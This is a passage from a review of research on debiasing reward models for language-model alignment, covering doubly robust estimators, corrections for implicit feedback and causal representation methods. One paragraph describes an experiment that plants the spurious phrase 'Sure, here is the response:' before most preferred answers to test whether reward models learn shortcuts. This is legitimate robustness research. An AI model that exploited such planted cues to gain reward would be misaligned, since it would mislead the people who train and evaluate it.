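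Negating every rating is a severe test, but it is an odd form of confounding because no variable links what people read to how they respond. Its strength also can't be varied. Most importantly, the method still worked because it had randomised ratings. With only a biased log, both parts of the method could be wrong at the same time.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested that case with a doubly robust estimator for choices between two answers. The estimator combines a model of people's preferences with the probabilities that the old language model gave to its answers. On generated film reviews, where they knew the correct value, they replaced the preference model with random numbers, the old language model with an untuned one, or both. Over 500 simulations, the error stayed large only when both were wrong, and it hardly improved beyond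 800 comparisons. On instructions from outside the training data, the method did about as well as three existing methods designed for noisy labels. It adjusts for which answers the old model tended to write, but not for which users wrote which queries, so it would not solve the problem that ρ represents.

### Corrections for feedback that users seldom give

Many logs contain no explicit choices, only signs of approval such as a user copying an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that users often copy good factual answers but rarely copy conversation, however much they like it. A missing copy is therefore ambiguous. If p is the probability that the user likes an answer and t the probability that a user who likes it copies it, the probability that an uncopied answer was liked is

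p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

If a user likes an answer with probability p and copies a liked answer with probability t, then with p = 0.6, the probability that an uncopied answer was liked is 13% for a factual answer with t = 0.9 and 55% for a conversational one with t = 0.2. The ImplicitRM method estimates p and t together and treats each uncopied answer as partly liked.

The experimenters simulated missing feedback in three preference datasets and tested the models on the original labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in true preferences that each model explained.

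| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The two standard corrections did worse than no correction in three of the six comparisons. They adjust for how often users respond, but the fault lies in counting every missing copy as a dislike, which they still do.

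Wang and colleagues also varied the share of liked answers that received a copy. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over no correction was about 0.65 when that share was 10% and 0.10 when it was 90%. Like the adversary's contribution, the lead grows with the distortion. But the log determines only the product pt. If 12% of users copy an answer, 60% may like it and a fifth of those copy it, or 20% may like it and three fifths of those copy it. ImplicitRM can separate these cases only through the form of its networks, and a real log would contain no true labels to check the result against.

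### Later attempts to change what the model learns

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use an adversarial method that does not require knowing the user's objective. Their model splits the embedding into two parts and calculates the reward from only the first. An adversary is trained to predict people's choices from the second part, and the model is trained to make those predictions fail. A separate penalty, called an information bottleneck, limits how much information the first part can contain.

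To test it, they added a false cue to the training data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. A model that relied only on the phrase would be right about 80% of the time on that data. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often before preferred and rejected answers. A standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with training on unaltered data, and the new model lost 1.7. On four datasets that neither model had trained on, the losses were 5.8 and 1.1 points. Without the added phrase, the new model's accuracy on those four datasets was 62.3%, and the standard model's was 59.7%.

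The adversary may not account for most of the improvement. An earlier model with a bottleneck but no adversary lost only 4.0 points, compared with 11.4 for the standard model. The adversary removes anything that predicts the choice from the discarded part. Because the planted phrase predicts the choice during training, the adversary on its own could push the phrase into the part that sets the reward.

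Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reward answers that stay close to the query. They train a decoder to reconstruct the query's embedding from an answer, then use the reconstruction error as an extra signal in training the reward model. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder favored an original answer over a rewrite in a different style up to 87.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. The signal therefore guards against stylistic cues but does not measure quality. It can also mislead on safety, because a proper refusal may look off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch it off when it conflicts too strongly with the human choice.

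Their decoder recognised rewrites better when trained on four answers to each of 20,000 queries than on one answer to each of 80,000, though the total number of answers was the same. Several answers to the same query share its meaning but differ in style, which lets the decoder separate meaning from style.

### Later attempts to change how the data are collected

The most direct way to remove the arrow from the user's objective to the query is to have people judge responses to queries they did not write. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) takes queries from other people's conversations and has three to five annotators independently judge the responses to each one. The preferences belong to the annotators, who may want something different from the person who asked. The dataset also keeps only the three judgements that agree most, which could hide real differences in objectives.

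Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, since a reason can reveal the objective behind a choice. The evidence for this so far comes from robotics. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that uses such reasons to ignore irrelevant features. When the background colour no longer matched the training data, the model predicted preferences correctly 79% of the time on one simulated pushing task and 90% on another.

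In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), participants first ranked answers to queries that the researchers had chosen, then wrote their own queries and ranked answers to those. A reward model trained only on the rankings for self-written queries could be tested on the same people's rankings for the assigned ones. This would measure the effect of letting users choose their queries, without needing synthetic labels.
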